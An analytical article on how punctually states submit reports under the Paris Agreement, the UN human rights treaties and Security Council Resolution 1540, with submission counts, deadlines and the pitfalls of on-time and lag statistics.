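# Late, missing and pro forma national submissions under international reporting and pledging duties

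## What states must submit, and what counts as late, missing or pro forma

Many international agreements require member states to submit documents such as a plan, an inventory, a declaration or an account of how they have carried out the agreement, often at fixed intervals for as long as they remain parties. A secretariat receives each document and usually posts it in a public registry, and in some systems a committee of experts reviews it. The duty to submit is procedural, meaning that it requires a formal step, such as submitting a report by a set date, whatever the report contains. Some treaties also let each state decide the substance of its commitment, so submitting the document is its main firm obligation to the others.

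Three such systems have a record long enough to study. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires climate plans and progress reports. The United Nations human rights treaties, the oldest from 1965, require reports on how a state protects the rights in each treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted by the UN Security Council in 2004, concerns the laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. An AI treaty would impose the same kind of duty if governments wrote their own policies under it and owed each other regular reports and updates.

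### Submitting and achieving

The Paris Agreement requires countries to report on their emissions and progress every two years in a biennial transparency report (BTR). The first was due by 31 December 2024. The UK government (2024), which describes these reports as "technical, factual", published its own on 27 December. Britain would have met its duty to report even if the figures had put it far behind its climate target, but a country that sent nothing would not have met that duty, even if its emissions were falling faster than anyone else's.

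Lawyers call submitting the document an "obligation of result", because the state must actually submit it. Counterintuitively, cutting the emissions is typically an "obligation of conduct", which a state meets by trying hard enough.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied the distinction to nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate plans that parties to the Paris Agreement set for themselves and must submit every five years. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), delivered on 23 July 2025, the Court held that preparing, communicating and maintaining NDCs is a procedural obligation of result, so a state that fails to do so is in breach. Carrying out the plan requires best efforts but no guarantee of success. A breach is an internationally wrongful act. The state must still submit the document and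 end the breach, and it owes reparation if another state can prove damage and a sufficiently direct causal link to the breach.

That last condition removes most of the financial risk of submitting a plan late, since it is hard to imagine a state proving what it lost because a neighbour's NDC came in October instead of February. The opinion is also advisory, and the Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot determine that a state is legally responsible. In practice, the main consequence of not submitting is that the duty to submit continues.

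### The texts and their dates

The *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016) contains the wording of the Paris duties. It was published by the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the Paris Agreement's parent treaty. Under Article 4, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs, and shall communicate one every five years. The article sets no calendar date, but the decision by which governments adopted the agreement requires parties to submit NDCs at least 9 to 12 months before the relevant annual conference, partly to give the secretariat time to write a synthesis of them. The 2025 conference opened in Belém, Brazil, on 10 November, and the deadline for that year's NDCs was 10 February, exactly nine months earlier.

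BTRs are based on Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, whose only word on timing is "regularly". A later conference decision set the deadline of 31 December 2024. The strength of the duty varies within a BTR. Every party "shall" provide an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress on its NDC. Developed countries "shall" also report the support they give to poorer ones, but the wording for adaptation to climate change is the weaker "should". According to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), least developed countries and small island states may submit at their discretion, and the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (the Paris compliance committee) does not treat the deadline as mandatory for them. The committee takes up missing submissions but cannot punish parties.

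Nine core UN human rights treaties and two optional protocols (additions that a state may join separately) require states to report. They have no common deadline, and the reporting period under each one starts when it enters into force for the particular state. The intervals below come from *Compliance by States parties with their reporting obligations* (2018), a note by the UN secretariat.

| Treaty on | Initial report due within | Periodic reports due every |
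|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1 year | 2 years (4 in practice) |
| Civil and political rights | 1 year | 3 to 7 years, as its committee requests |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 2 years | 5 years |
| Discrimination against women | 1 year | 4 years |
| Torture | 1 year | 4 years |
| Rights of the child | 2 years | 5 years |
| Migrant workers | 1 year | 5 years |
| Persons with disabilities | 2 years | 4 years |
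| Enforced disappearance | 2 years | Only on request |

Reports under the racial discrimination treaty are in practice due every four years, because states may merge two reports into one. The two optional protocols, both to the child rights treaty, each require an initial report within two years, after which the state covers the subject in its next child rights report. A state that had joined all the treaties would have to submit a little under two periodic reports a year, indefinitely.

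Some of these deadlines can also shift. Under the treaty on civil and political rights, the interval starts when the committee considers the previous report, so if the committee is slow, the state's next report is due later. Under the same treaty, states get an extra year if they use the "simplified" procedure, in which the committee sends questions and the state's answers serve as its report.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* uses weaker language for reporting than for states' other main duties. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members when responding to threats to peace. In the first three paragraphs, the Council "decides" that all states "shall" refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, pass laws against it, and control the relevant materials. In paragraph 4, the Council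 sets up the 1540 Committee, which receives the national reports, but only "calls upon" states to present a first report within six months, by 28 October 2004.

On the ordinary reading, "decides" creates an obligation and "calls upon" makes a request. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) kept to that distinction in an October 2025 briefing, using "obliges" for the ban on support and "calls upon" for the reports. A summary by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, reverses the verbs, with states "obliged" to report and only called upon to legislate. The distinction affects whether a missing report is a breach. A party that sends no NDC has broken a treaty, while a state that never answered the 1540 Committee has ignored a request from the Security Council, which is hard to call a breach.

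Under the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, the Council only encourages states to provide further information after their first report, "when appropriate" or when the committee asks, and each state chooses the format and contents. Updates have no due date, so they cannot be late.

### Late, missing and pro forma

A late submission is a required document that arrives after its due date. A missing submission is one that has not arrived by the date of the count. The same report can therefore be missing in April and late in July, so a figure for missing reports means little without its date. UN human rights officials call reports they expected but have not received "overdue", so "overdue" in their tables means the same as "missing" here.

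Official lists of problem cases are a poor guide to lateness. Six parties to the Paris Agreement submitted their NDCs after the 10 February 2025 deadline but before the agreement's compliance committee finished its meeting in early April. The committee opened no case on any of them, so its caseload does not show that they were late.

It can even be unclear whether a state has submitted the required document. The UNFCCC report records that committee members disagreed about the word "successive" in Article 4. Some thought that a new NDC must in principle have a later end date than the current one. Others would accept a plan that went beyond its predecessor in some other way, and a third group tied the word to the five-year cycle and to the global stocktake, the periodic review of collective progress. The requirement to "maintain" an NDC proved much easier to satisfy, because the committee agreed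 that a party does so if the registry holds one whose time frame covers the present. In 2025 the committee could therefore find that 171 parties had communicated no new NDC by early April and, three months later, that all 195 had maintained one.

A pro forma submission satisfies the duty to submit but adds little or no new information or commitment. Examples would be an NDC that only rewords the previous target, or a human rights report that only reprints the constitution. No registry records whether a submission is pro forma, so someone has to read the document and judge.

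In climate law, the judgement that a submission is pro forma now has some legal weight. The Court held in the United Nations opinion that "mere formal preparation" of NDCs is not enough, that each plan must be more demanding than the last, and that it must reflect the state's highest possible ambition. On that view, an empty NDC may breach Article 4 of the Paris Agreement even though the registry lists it as submitted. But the Court also accepted that the agreement does not prescribe precisely what counts as a progression, so the standard has no defined threshold. Resolution 1540 sets no standard or threshold for what a first report must contain, so a one-page letter would do.

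### Measuring punctuality

Three measures are common in work on these duties. The on-time rate is the share of states bound by a duty that submitted by the due date. The cumulative rate is the share that had submitted by a stated later date. The reporting lag is the time between the due date and submission.

In an invented example, ten states, A to J, owe a report on 31 December. The date is optional for C, I and J, as it is for small island states under the Paris Agreement. A, B and C submit on time. D submits 1 month late, E 3 months, F 7, G 11 and H 20. I and J never submit.

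| Date of the count | Submitted, of all ten | Submitted, of the seven with a binding date | On time, of reports received so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due date | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 6 months later | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 12 months later | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 24 months later | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

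The figures in the table range from 29 to 100 per cent, and all of them are correct. The first row gives the on-time rate in its first two columns, and the rows beneath give cumulative rates. An official could report full compliance by using the rate after two years and leaving out the three states with an optional date. The last column is the most misleading. It starts at 100 per cent because only punctual states have submitted by the due date, and it falls as late submissions arrive, even though the number of on-time submissions stays the same.

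Average lags are also misleading, though less obviously, because they leave out the worst performers, the states that never submit. After 12 months, the four late reports have an average lag of 5.5 months. After 24 months, H has also submitted and the average is 8.4 months. Neither figure includes I or J, which have still not submitted. The median lag for all ten states is safer, because it is 5 months, midway between E and F, whether or not I and J ever submit.

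The Commonwealth Secretariat (2026) reviewed the first BTRs across the 56 Commonwealth countries, which include developed states, least developed countries and small islands. If all 56 were the denominator, a low on-time rate would count states that had no binding deadline along with states that missed one.

The overdue rate also depends on whether one counts states or reports. A state that belonged to ten human rights treaties and had an 85 per cent chance of being up to date on each would have at least one report overdue about 80 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80), if its lapses were independent. Real lapses probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but the share of states with something overdue will still be higher than the share of reports that are overdue.

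### What each kind of evidence can show

Registry counts are the strongest evidence on this subject because they cover every state and establish whether and when a document arrived. They do contain errors. The United Nations note on human rights reporting gives the number of states with overdue reports on 31 December 2017 as 163 in one paragraph and 160 in another. Its tables use original due dates, and the secretariat warned of discrepancies for states that had since received new ones. In the climate registry, an NDC still in force could be listed as "archived" and one that had not yet begun as "active", until the secretariat changed the system in 2025 to allow several active plans at once. Errors this small hardly affect a finding that most states are late. The main limitation of counts is that a careful 200-page report and a pro forma one count equally.

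Content studies identify pro forma submissions by having researchers read the documents and score them, for instance on whether a new target is stricter than the old one. This is the only way to find such submissions in any number. The results depend on the threshold the researchers choose, and they cover only the documents that exist. If the least willing governments are also the ones that submit nothing, the sample makes the system look better than it is. A good document is also weak evidence of good conduct, since a government can report its failures fully and candidly.

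Most explanations for lateness come from the late states themselves. After its April 2025 meeting, the Paris compliance committee notified the parties without a new NDC, and by its July meeting 23 of them had replied. The committee noted several difficulties from these replies and a few about BTRs, including shortages of staff and money, missing emissions data, changes of government and armed conflict. Many of these accounts are surely true, but a government writing to a committee that has just opened a case against it has every reason to cite staffing rather than indifference, and most of the notified parties had not replied. Statistical studies can check such accounts by comparing prompt and late states on income, administrative capacity or the number of reports they owe, but causes that tend to occur together are hard to separate this way. Rich states tend to have more officials, more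 stable ministries and longer practice at reporting, so a correlation with income could reflect any of these.

Before-and-after comparisons show whether states submit after a committee acts. Eight parties communicated NDCs between the April and July meetings, but the committee's letters may not have been the cause, because governments were already finishing their plans for the November conference. The committee had also decided to write to every party without a new NDC, so there was no group of late states without letters for comparison. If it had written to a randomly chosen half of these parties and held the other letters back for three months, the difference between the two halves would have given a much better estimate of a letter's effect.

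## Submission counts: climate pledges and progress reports

Under the Paris Agreement, the first progress reports (BTRs) were due on 31 December 2024 and new climate plans (NDCs) were due six weeks later, on 10 February 2025. About 60 per cent of the parties bound by the December deadline met it. Fewer than one in ten parties met the February deadline, and it took until autumn for half of all parties to submit their plans.

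### The 2025 pledges

At each meeting, the Paris compliance committee counts the parties that have no new NDC. Its 2025 counts are in the UNFCCC annual report on the committee's work, and its 2026 counts are in the UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). The figure for 9 November 2025 comes from an update to the UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), the secretariat's summary of the plans it has received.

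| Date of the count | Months after the deadline | Parties with a new NDC | Parties without one | Share submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 0 | 13 to 18 of 195 | 177 to 182 | 7 to 9% |
| 4 April 2025 | 2 | 24 of 195 | 171 | 12% |
| 18 July 2025 | 5 | 32 of 195 | 163 | 16% |
| 2 October 2025 | 8 | 65 of 195 | 130 | 33% |
| 9 November 2025 | 9 | 113 of 195 | 82 | 58% |
| 27 March 2026 | 13 | 139 of 194 | 55 | 72% |
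| 10 July 2026 | 17 | 149 of 194 | 45 | 77% |
| 18 November 2026 (draft text) | 21 | 167 of 194 | 27 | 86% |

The last figure has less authority than the others. It comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments discussed but did not adopt at COP31, the climate conference held in Turkey in November 2026. Stiell (2026), the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the text "failed to find consensus". The count is plausible, since an earlier version of the draft with the same title (UNFCCC, 2026) gave 163 parties on 9 November.

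The number of parties to the Paris Agreement fell from 195 to 194 in January 2026, when the United States' withdrawal took effect, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). The United States had submitted its NDC in December 2024, well before the deadline. Its submission no longer counts, so the 65 parties that had submitted by October and the 75 more by March add up to 139 instead of 140.

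Counts of plans submitted by the deadline differ slightly. Dunne (2025) counted 13 by the evening of 10 February, or 6.7 per cent of parties, in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, published by the climate news site Carbon Brief. The 95 per cent in the headline is rounded up from 93. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, IISD (2025), counted 15, adding Botswana and Lesotho to the same 13. The compliance committee gave no on-time figure, but it found that 171 of the 195 parties had no new NDC in early April and that six had submitted between the deadline and then, which implies that 18 were on time (195 − 171 − 6).

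The counts probably used different criteria. Dunne and IISD were looking for plans for 2035. The committee asked whether a party had communicated a new NDC, and its members did not agree that a new NDC must run beyond the end date of the old one. They did note that it had to draw on the first global stocktake, so it could not predate the adoption of the stocktake's outcome on 13 December 2023. The committee could therefore count a government that revised its 2030 target in mid-2024 as on time, while Carbon Brief counted it as missing. This probably explains the three extra parties, but it is unconfirmed because the committee published totals without names. Timing may explain the difference over Botswana and Lesotho, since IISD counted nine days after Carbon Brief and some plans may have appeared in the registry late.

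None of this changes the result much. The on-time rate was 6.7, 7.7 or 9.2 per cent.

### How late the typical party was

With 195 parties, the median party is the 98th to submit. The committee counted 65 submitting parties on 2 October 2025 and the secretariat counted 113 on 9 November, so the 98th submitted between those dates. Those dates are 234 and 272 days after the deadline, so the median lag is between 7.7 and 8.9 months.

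The 48 parties that submitted in between include the European Union and its 27 member states, which submitted one joint plan that the secretariat counts as 28 parties. The other 20 alone could have raised the total only from 65 to 85, so the 98th party to submit was either in the EU group or one of the next few after it. The median lag for the whole world is therefore close to the EU's own lag. If the 48 parties had submitted at an even pace, the 98th would have submitted on about 28 October, 260 days late.

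The 28 EU parties share one plan and could reasonably be counted once. That would leave 168 separate submitters, of which 86 had submitted by 9 November 2025. The median submission would then fall shortly before that date, nearly nine months late, so the estimate hardly depends on how the EU is counted.

Submissions bunched around two dates other than the legal deadline. Between 10 February and mid-July, fewer than three parties a month submitted. The pace rose to about 13 a month between mid-July and 2 October, and 48 parties submitted in the 38 days before COP30, the November 2025 conference in Belém. The total reached 122 by the end of the conference, according to the decision governments adopted there, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). The pace then fell to about four a month, and to about three by the spring of 2026.

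The conference explains the second rush, and an informal cut-off probably explains much of the first. In a speech on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline, Stiell, the UN's most senior climate official, said it was sensible for governments to take somewhat longer if that improved their plans. He added, Dunne reported, that the secretariat needed the plans by September at the latest to include them in its synthesis report. The speech can hardly have caused the lateness, because governments still months from finishing would have missed the deadline anyway. But governments now knew from Stiell that plans submitted more than seven months late could still be included in the report.

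The secretariat had received plans from 64 parties by 30 September, so two thirds of the parties missed the informal deadline too.

### Weighting by emissions

A count of parties gives Andorra the same weight as China. Dunne calculated that parties missing the deadline produced 83 per cent of global emissions and nearly 80 per cent of the world's economic output. Those that met it therefore produced about 17 per cent of emissions, more than double their share of the parties, largely because they included the United States. IISD thought even this figure optimistic, since the new US administration had already signalled that it would leave the agreement.

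The share of emissions covered then rose much faster than the number of parties submitting. The 64 parties that met the September cut-off produced about 30 per cent of 2019 emissions, according to the IPS news agency report *Global Emissions Falling Too Slowly, Expert Urges Renewables Push, Fair Finance* (2025). Less than six weeks later the share was 69 per cent, because China and the EU had submitted.

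After that it almost stopped rising. The UN's 2026 synthesis report covered 154 parties and 71 per cent of emissions, according to an AFP story, Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Forty-two more parties had submitted, but the United States, one of the largest emitters, was no longer in the covered group. (The IEA figure for March 2026 is a little higher, at close to 75 per cent, but covers only energy-related emissions.)

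The missed deadline therefore mattered somewhat less for estimates of future warming than the count of parties suggests, and the autumn recovery mattered much more. The simple count is the better measure of whether states meet deadlines, because every party has the same duty.

### What the missing pledges did to the UN's estimates

In 2025, many plans arrived after the cut-off for the secretariat's synthesis, although the early deadline should have left time to add them up before the conference. The synthesis, published on 28 October, covered 64 parties. To include the later plans, Stiell sent governments a three-page update covering 113 parties on 10 November, the opening day of the conference.

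The UNFCCC update projected that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12 per cent below their 2019 level, with a range of 7 to 18 per cent. Excluding land use, it put the 2035 emissions of the 113 parties at 32.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and the world total at 49.4 billion. The remaining 17.3 billion tonnes, or 35 per cent of the total, came from scenarios rather than pledges. Some of this was international aviation and shipping, which NDCs do not cover. For parties with no 2035 target, the secretariat assumed that emissions would either stay constant after the party's last target or move towards its long-term target. It found that the two assumptions gave similar results, but this does not show that those parties' emissions would follow either path.

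A year later the estimate had fallen by about half. The 2026 report projected a cut of 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets. Geo News compares this with 10 per cent the previous year, slightly lower than the 12 per cent in the November update. AFP attributes the drop to the US withdrawal, but also notes that the 2025 estimate relied on modelled pledges because so many were missing. The two changes happened together and AFP does not separate their effects, so the whole revision should not be attributed to late plans. However, about a third of the estimate that delegates used in Belém was assumption, and punctual submissions would have reduced that share.

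Late submissions also left gaps in the 2026 report. Eighteen months after the deadline, it still did not cover 40 parties, and nine more submitted between its August cut-off and 9 November.

### The rounds of 2015 and 2020

Most countries also missed the February 2020 deadline for NDCs, publishing their plans later in 2020 or in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dunne, a journalist, counted only five countries (under 3 per cent) that met that deadline, compared with 7 per cent in 2025.

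Most parties eventually submitted. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) counted new or updated NDCs from 180 of 195 parties by 25 September 2023, which is 92 per cent after three and a half years. Twenty parties submitted in the final year of that period, some possibly for the second time, so the total a year earlier was between 160 and 180, or 82 to 92 per cent after 31 months.

If the COP31 draft is right, 86 per cent of parties had submitted after 21 months in the 2025 round, so it was probably no slower than the 2020 round and may have been quicker. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figures include updates to existing plans, which can take less work than a first target for 2035, and because the pandemic makes 2020 a poor baseline. In both rounds, very few parties submitted on time, but the great majority did so within about two and a half years. Fifteen parties had submitted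 nothing new for the 2020 round after three and a half years, and 27 were missing from the latest count for 2025.

The 2015 plans provide no comparable on-time rate because Article 4 of the Paris Agreement did not yet bind any government to a date. Governments drew up most of the plans before adopting the Agreement, which entered into force on 4 November 2016.

### The first transparency reports

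The BTR counts need a different denominator because least developed countries and small island states had no binding deadline. According to the UNFCCC report on the July 2026 meeting, 119 of the 194 current parties are in neither group. Adding back the United States gives 120 parties bound by the deadline and 75 that could submit at their discretion.

In early April 2025, 37 of the 120 parties were still missing something, so 83 had submitted everything required. Eleven parties had submitted after the deadline, which leaves about 72, or 60 per cent, on time. The later figures in the table are cumulative.

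| Date of the count | Bound parties with all required parts submitted | Share | Least developed and small island states with a BTR (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | about 72 of 120 | 60% | 13 | 17% |
| 4 April 2025 | 83 of 120 | 69% | 14 | 19% |
| 18 July 2025 | 87 of 120 | 73% | 16 | 21% |
| 2 October 2025 | 92 of 120 | 77% | 17 | 23% |
| 27 March 2026 | 104 of 119 | 87% | 26 | 35% |
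| 10 July 2026 | 105 of 119 | 88% | 28 | 37% |

Among parties bound by the deadline, the median lag is zero. Among all 195 parties, it is between three and six and a half months, because 97 had submitted by 4 April and the 98th, which is the median, submitted between then and 18 July.

The committee lists a party's BTR as missing if any required part is absent, but it does not check NDCs in this way. Of the 37 parties listed in April 2025, 30 had sent no emissions inventory, 33 had sent no information on progress towards their NDC, and two developed countries had not reported the support they give to poorer ones. Seven parties were therefore listed even though they had sent an inventory. The 60 per cent figure for reports is, if anything, harsh compared with the figure for NDCs.

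Developed countries also had to submit a document on the same day setting out the climate finance they expect to provide. There is no usable on-time rate for this document because committee members disagreed about which countries had to submit it. Some wanted to go by how a party describes itself in its biennial transparency report, others by the list of donor countries annexed to the parent treaty.

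The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) gives a total of 208 cases of unmet obligations, made up of 171 parties without a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and 37 without a full biennial transparency report (BTR). Any party missing both is counted twice. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), from the US think tank Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), incorrectly states that 208 parties failed to meet their obligations in 2025, which is more parties than the agreement has ever had.

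The discretion given to poorer and smaller states has a large effect on the overall total. In July 2026, 47 of the 61 parties that had not submitted a first report in full had no binding date. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a policy brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, counted BTRs from 138 parties in October 2026 and called the first round a solid start. The UNFCCC draft from COP31 counted 140 on 17 November, or 72 per cent of all parties. At almost the same date, 86 per cent had submitted a new NDC, although reports had been far ahead of NDCs at the deadline.

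Among parties with a binding date, a larger share submitted progress reports than climate pledges, but the gap narrowed over time. It was about 50 percentage points at the deadlines, 19 points nine months later (77 per cent against 58), and 11 points after about a year and a half (88 against 77). The two duties differ much more in how punctually states submit than in whether they eventually do.

### Why reports arrived sooner than pledges

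Differences in which countries each deadline bound do not explain the gap in on-time submissions. Four of the 15 parties that IISD lists as submitting their NDCs on time are least developed countries or small island states: Lesotho, the Marshall Islands, Saint Lucia and Singapore. Comparing on-time rates for pledges and progress reports within each group of countries is fairer.

| Group | NDC on time | BTR on time |
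|---|---|---|
| Least developed and small island states (75) | 4 (5%) | 13 (17%) |
| All other parties (120) | 11 (9%) | about 72 (60%) |

Both groups were more punctual with the BTR than with the NDC, although the poorer and smaller states were free to postpone the BTR and had a duty to submit the NDC. The finding for those states would hold even if all three of the committee's extra parties belonged to their group.

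The EU's joint plan accounts for part of the gap, since one slow decision made 28 parties late. If the EU had submitted on time, the committee would have counted 46 parties (24 per cent) as punctual instead of 18, which is still far below 60 per cent.

Some members of the compliance committee pointed to how the NDC deadline was set. The BTR deadline was a calendar date, but parties had to work out the NDC deadline from the date of a conference. The members called a clear and explicit deadline for the next NDC round critically important. It might help, but it is hard to believe that many governments missed the February 2025 deadline because they could not work out the date. Stiell's September cut-off was clear, and only a third of parties met it.

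Funding is another possible explanation. An international fund, the Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency, secured funding for every developing country's first and second BTRs, according to C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), which may well explain why so many developing countries reported on time. But UN teams also helped 61 countries prepare their NDCs, according to UNSDG's *NDC Insights Series*, a publication of the UN's development agencies, and funding cannot explain why rich countries were late.

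Developed countries are the most informative group here because they had the staff and money to prepare both a climate pledge (NDC) and a progress report. By early April 2025, only two of them had failed to report the support they give. Among major donors, only New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their NDCs on time. Canada and Japan were a few days late, and Australia, Norway and the entire EU took months longer. Much the same ministries produced both documents in the same winter, so a lack of capacity cannot be the main reason these countries' pledges were late.

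The two documents require different kinds of decision. A BTR mostly describes what has already happened, and officials can write it without asking ministers for a new commitment. An NDC sets a target for the next decade, so departments with opposed interests have to agree on it. An election can also delay it. Dunne reported that Australia put off its NDC until after its May 2025 election. A government may also gain by waiting to see what its competitors promise. A late NDC leaves no obvious gap, because the old one stays in force, whereas a party without a first BTR had no earlier one to point to.

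This account fits the figures best, but it rests on one round of BTRs. The second BTRs are due on 31 December 2026, and as of early December it is not yet clear how many parties will be on time. Continued funding and a now familiar format should help, but 22 parties completed their first report only between October 2025 and March 2026, leaving little time to prepare another, and by mid-November experts had finished reviewing only 112 of the 140 first reports. The next NDCs should test the committee members' argument about clear deadlines more directly, because UNFCCC has already announced an exact date for them, 11 February 2030, unless governments decide otherwise.

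## Submission counts: human rights treaty reports

The oldest UN human rights treaty has required reports for more than fifty years, long enough to show what happens to states that fall behind, whereas the Paris Agreement's reporting duties have been through only a round or two. According to a United Nations note, only 17 per cent of states had no overdue reports under any human rights treaty they had joined as of 31 December 2017. The rest owed 578 reports, of which 172 were more than ten years late.

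### The count since 2000

| Date of the count | States with nothing overdue | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2000 | 6 of 193 (3%) | 1,237, counting every missed round |
| 2015 | 29 of 196 (15%) | not given |
| 2016 | 25 of 197 (13%) | not given |
| 1 March 2017 | 36 of 196 (18%) | 574 (280 initial, 294 periodic) |
| 31 December 2017 | 34 of 197 (17%) | 578 (266 initial, 312 periodic) |

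The number of missing reports appears to have halved after 2000 only because the sources count them differently. The 2000 figure comes from the United Nations' *Status of the International Human Rights Instruments* (2000), which counts each missed round separately, so Sierra Leone has 13 missing reports on racial discrimination alone. The 2017 notes count at most one missing report per state and treaty.

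The share of states with nothing overdue is a fairer comparison, and it rose even though the counts covered six treaties in 2000 and nine treaties and two protocols in 2017. In 2000, only Finland and Kyrgyzstan had joined all six treaties and had no reports overdue. The other four states with nothing overdue had joined only the child rights treaty.

The March 2017 figure is probably a little too high, because that United Nations note lists Belarus, China, the Cook Islands and Ecuador as fully compliant but also as each having one overdue report. Without them, the share would be 16 per cent. The group of compliant states also changes quickly. Of the 36 states listed as compliant in March, 13 had fallen behind by December, and 11 others had caught up.

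Being up to date with treaty reports does not indicate a good human rights record. At the end of 2017, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia had no overdue reports, while France and Japan each had one, Finland and Switzerland each had two, and Iceland had three.

About 34 per cent of treaty memberships had a missing report at that date. If lapses at that rate were independent of one another, about 97 per cent of states would have had at least one missing report. The actual figure was 83 per cent, so lapses cluster in particular states. The 44 states with five or more missing reports accounted for about half of all missing reports.

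For the treaty on discrimination against women, IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN’s walls* (2026), a statement by a women's rights group, cites a more recent UN count of ten states with overdue periodic reports in May 2025, compared with 45 at the end of 2017. Much of this fall may come from the new due dates states receive under the simplified (question-and-answer) procedure. In June 2026, UN officials told the chairs of the treaty bodies (the expert committees that review the reports) that the women's committee was still waiting for many reports under that procedure. The remark is in an automatic, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026).

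### Differences between the treaties

The table gives the position on 31 December 2017.

| Treaty on | Parties | Initial reports missing | Periodic reports missing | Share of parties with a report missing | More than 10 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 179 | 14 | 73 | 49% | 39 |
| Torture | 162 | 27 | 46 | 45% | 21 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 166 | 27 | 42 | 42% | 31 |
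| Civil and political rights | 169 | 15 | 51 | 39% | 25 |
| Sale of children (protocol) | 173 | 61 | none due | 35% | 26 |
| Persons with disabilities | 175 | 52 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Rights of the child | 196 | 4 | 50 | 28% | 6 |
| Discrimination against women | 189 | 4 | 45 | 26% | 5 |
| Children in armed conflict (protocol) | 167 | 43 | none due | 26% | 19 |
| Enforced disappearance | 58 | 15 | on request | 26% | 0 |
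| Migrant workers | 51 | 4 | 5 | 18% | 0 |

Nearly every party to the treaties on women and children had submitted at least a first report. More than a third of the parties to the treaty on the sale of children had never submitted one, although the parties to all these treaties were largely the same governments. A state's general attitude to reporting therefore cannot fully explain whether it submits a report.

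The last column contains zeros partly because some of the treaties are recent. Governments adopted the treaties on disability and enforced disappearance in 2006, so no report under them could have been ten years late by 2017. Under the older treaties, initial reports tend to stay missing longer than periodic ones. Of the 266 missing initial reports, 103 were more than ten years late, compared with 69 of the 312 missing periodic reports.

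### A two-year duty in practice

The racial discrimination treaty formally requires a report every two years, the shortest interval, and has the highest share of parties with a report missing. The United Nations' *Status of submission of reports by States Parties* (2025), the treaty committee's list for 8 September 2025, names 74 states with overdue reports.

| Age of the oldest overdue report | States |
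|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 15 |
| 5 to 10 years | 12 |
| 10 to 20 years | 25 |
| More than 20 years | 22 |

The median state among the 74 on the list has owed its oldest report for just over 15 years. Fourteen of the states have never submitted an initial report. Liberia's was due in December 1977, and 23 periodic reports have fallen due since. Sierra Leone owes an even older report, a supplementary one due in March 1975. Australia, Belgium, Canada, China and Japan are also on the list, but each is less than five years late. Malta is the only European Union member among the 47 states more than ten years late.

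Fewer states are late than in 2000, but the late ones are much further behind. In 2000, 126 of the treaty's 154 parties (82 per cent) had a report overdue. The 74 states on the 2025 list would be about 41 per cent of the 2017 membership. However, the number of overdue reports, counting each missed round separately, rose from 432 to roughly 700. Many states that were one or two rounds behind caught up, while a smaller group kept missing a round every two years.

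### Combined reports

The committee accepts combined reports, in which one document fulfils a state's reporting duty for several rounds, so Liberia can catch up without writing 24 separate reports. In 2019 Afghanistan submitted its second to sixteenth periodic reports as a single document, the earliest of which was due in 1986. Uganda's 2025 report covered nine rounds, the first of which was due twenty years earlier.

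States almost always combine their reports. Of the 41 reports awaiting review on the September 2025 list, 39 combined two or more rounds. The 41 reports covered 149 rounds in total, or between three and four each on average. At two years a round, the average report covers about seven years. The formal interval is therefore a poor guide to how often the committee receives a report from a state, even one that is up to date.

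Combining reports is sensible, because nobody would gain from 24 separate accounts of Liberia since 1977. It also means that a late state does less work than a punctual one. A state that reported every two years would write five reports in a decade, while a state that waited ten years could write one and also have no reports overdue. That one report might be harder to write, since officials would have to reconstruct events from before their time, but it is unlikely to take as much work as five.

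### What a state owes in ten years

Officials and academics often attribute late or thin reports to "reporting fatigue", meaning that states have more overlapping reporting duties than their staff and attention can cover. The number of reports a state owes depends on the intervals set in the treaties. A treaty with a four-year interval, for example, requires 2.5 reports in ten years. In the table below, the second column is for a state that has already submitted its initial reports, and the third is for one that joins all the treaties at once.

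| Treaty on | Periodic reports in ten years | All reports in a new party's first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination (every 4 years in practice) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Civil and political rights | 1.4 to 3.3 | 2 to 4 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 2 | 2 |
| Discrimination against women | 2.5 | 3 |
| Torture | 2.5 | 3 |
| Rights of the child | 2 | 2 |
| The two child rights protocols | 0 | 2 |
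| Migrant workers | 2 | 2 |
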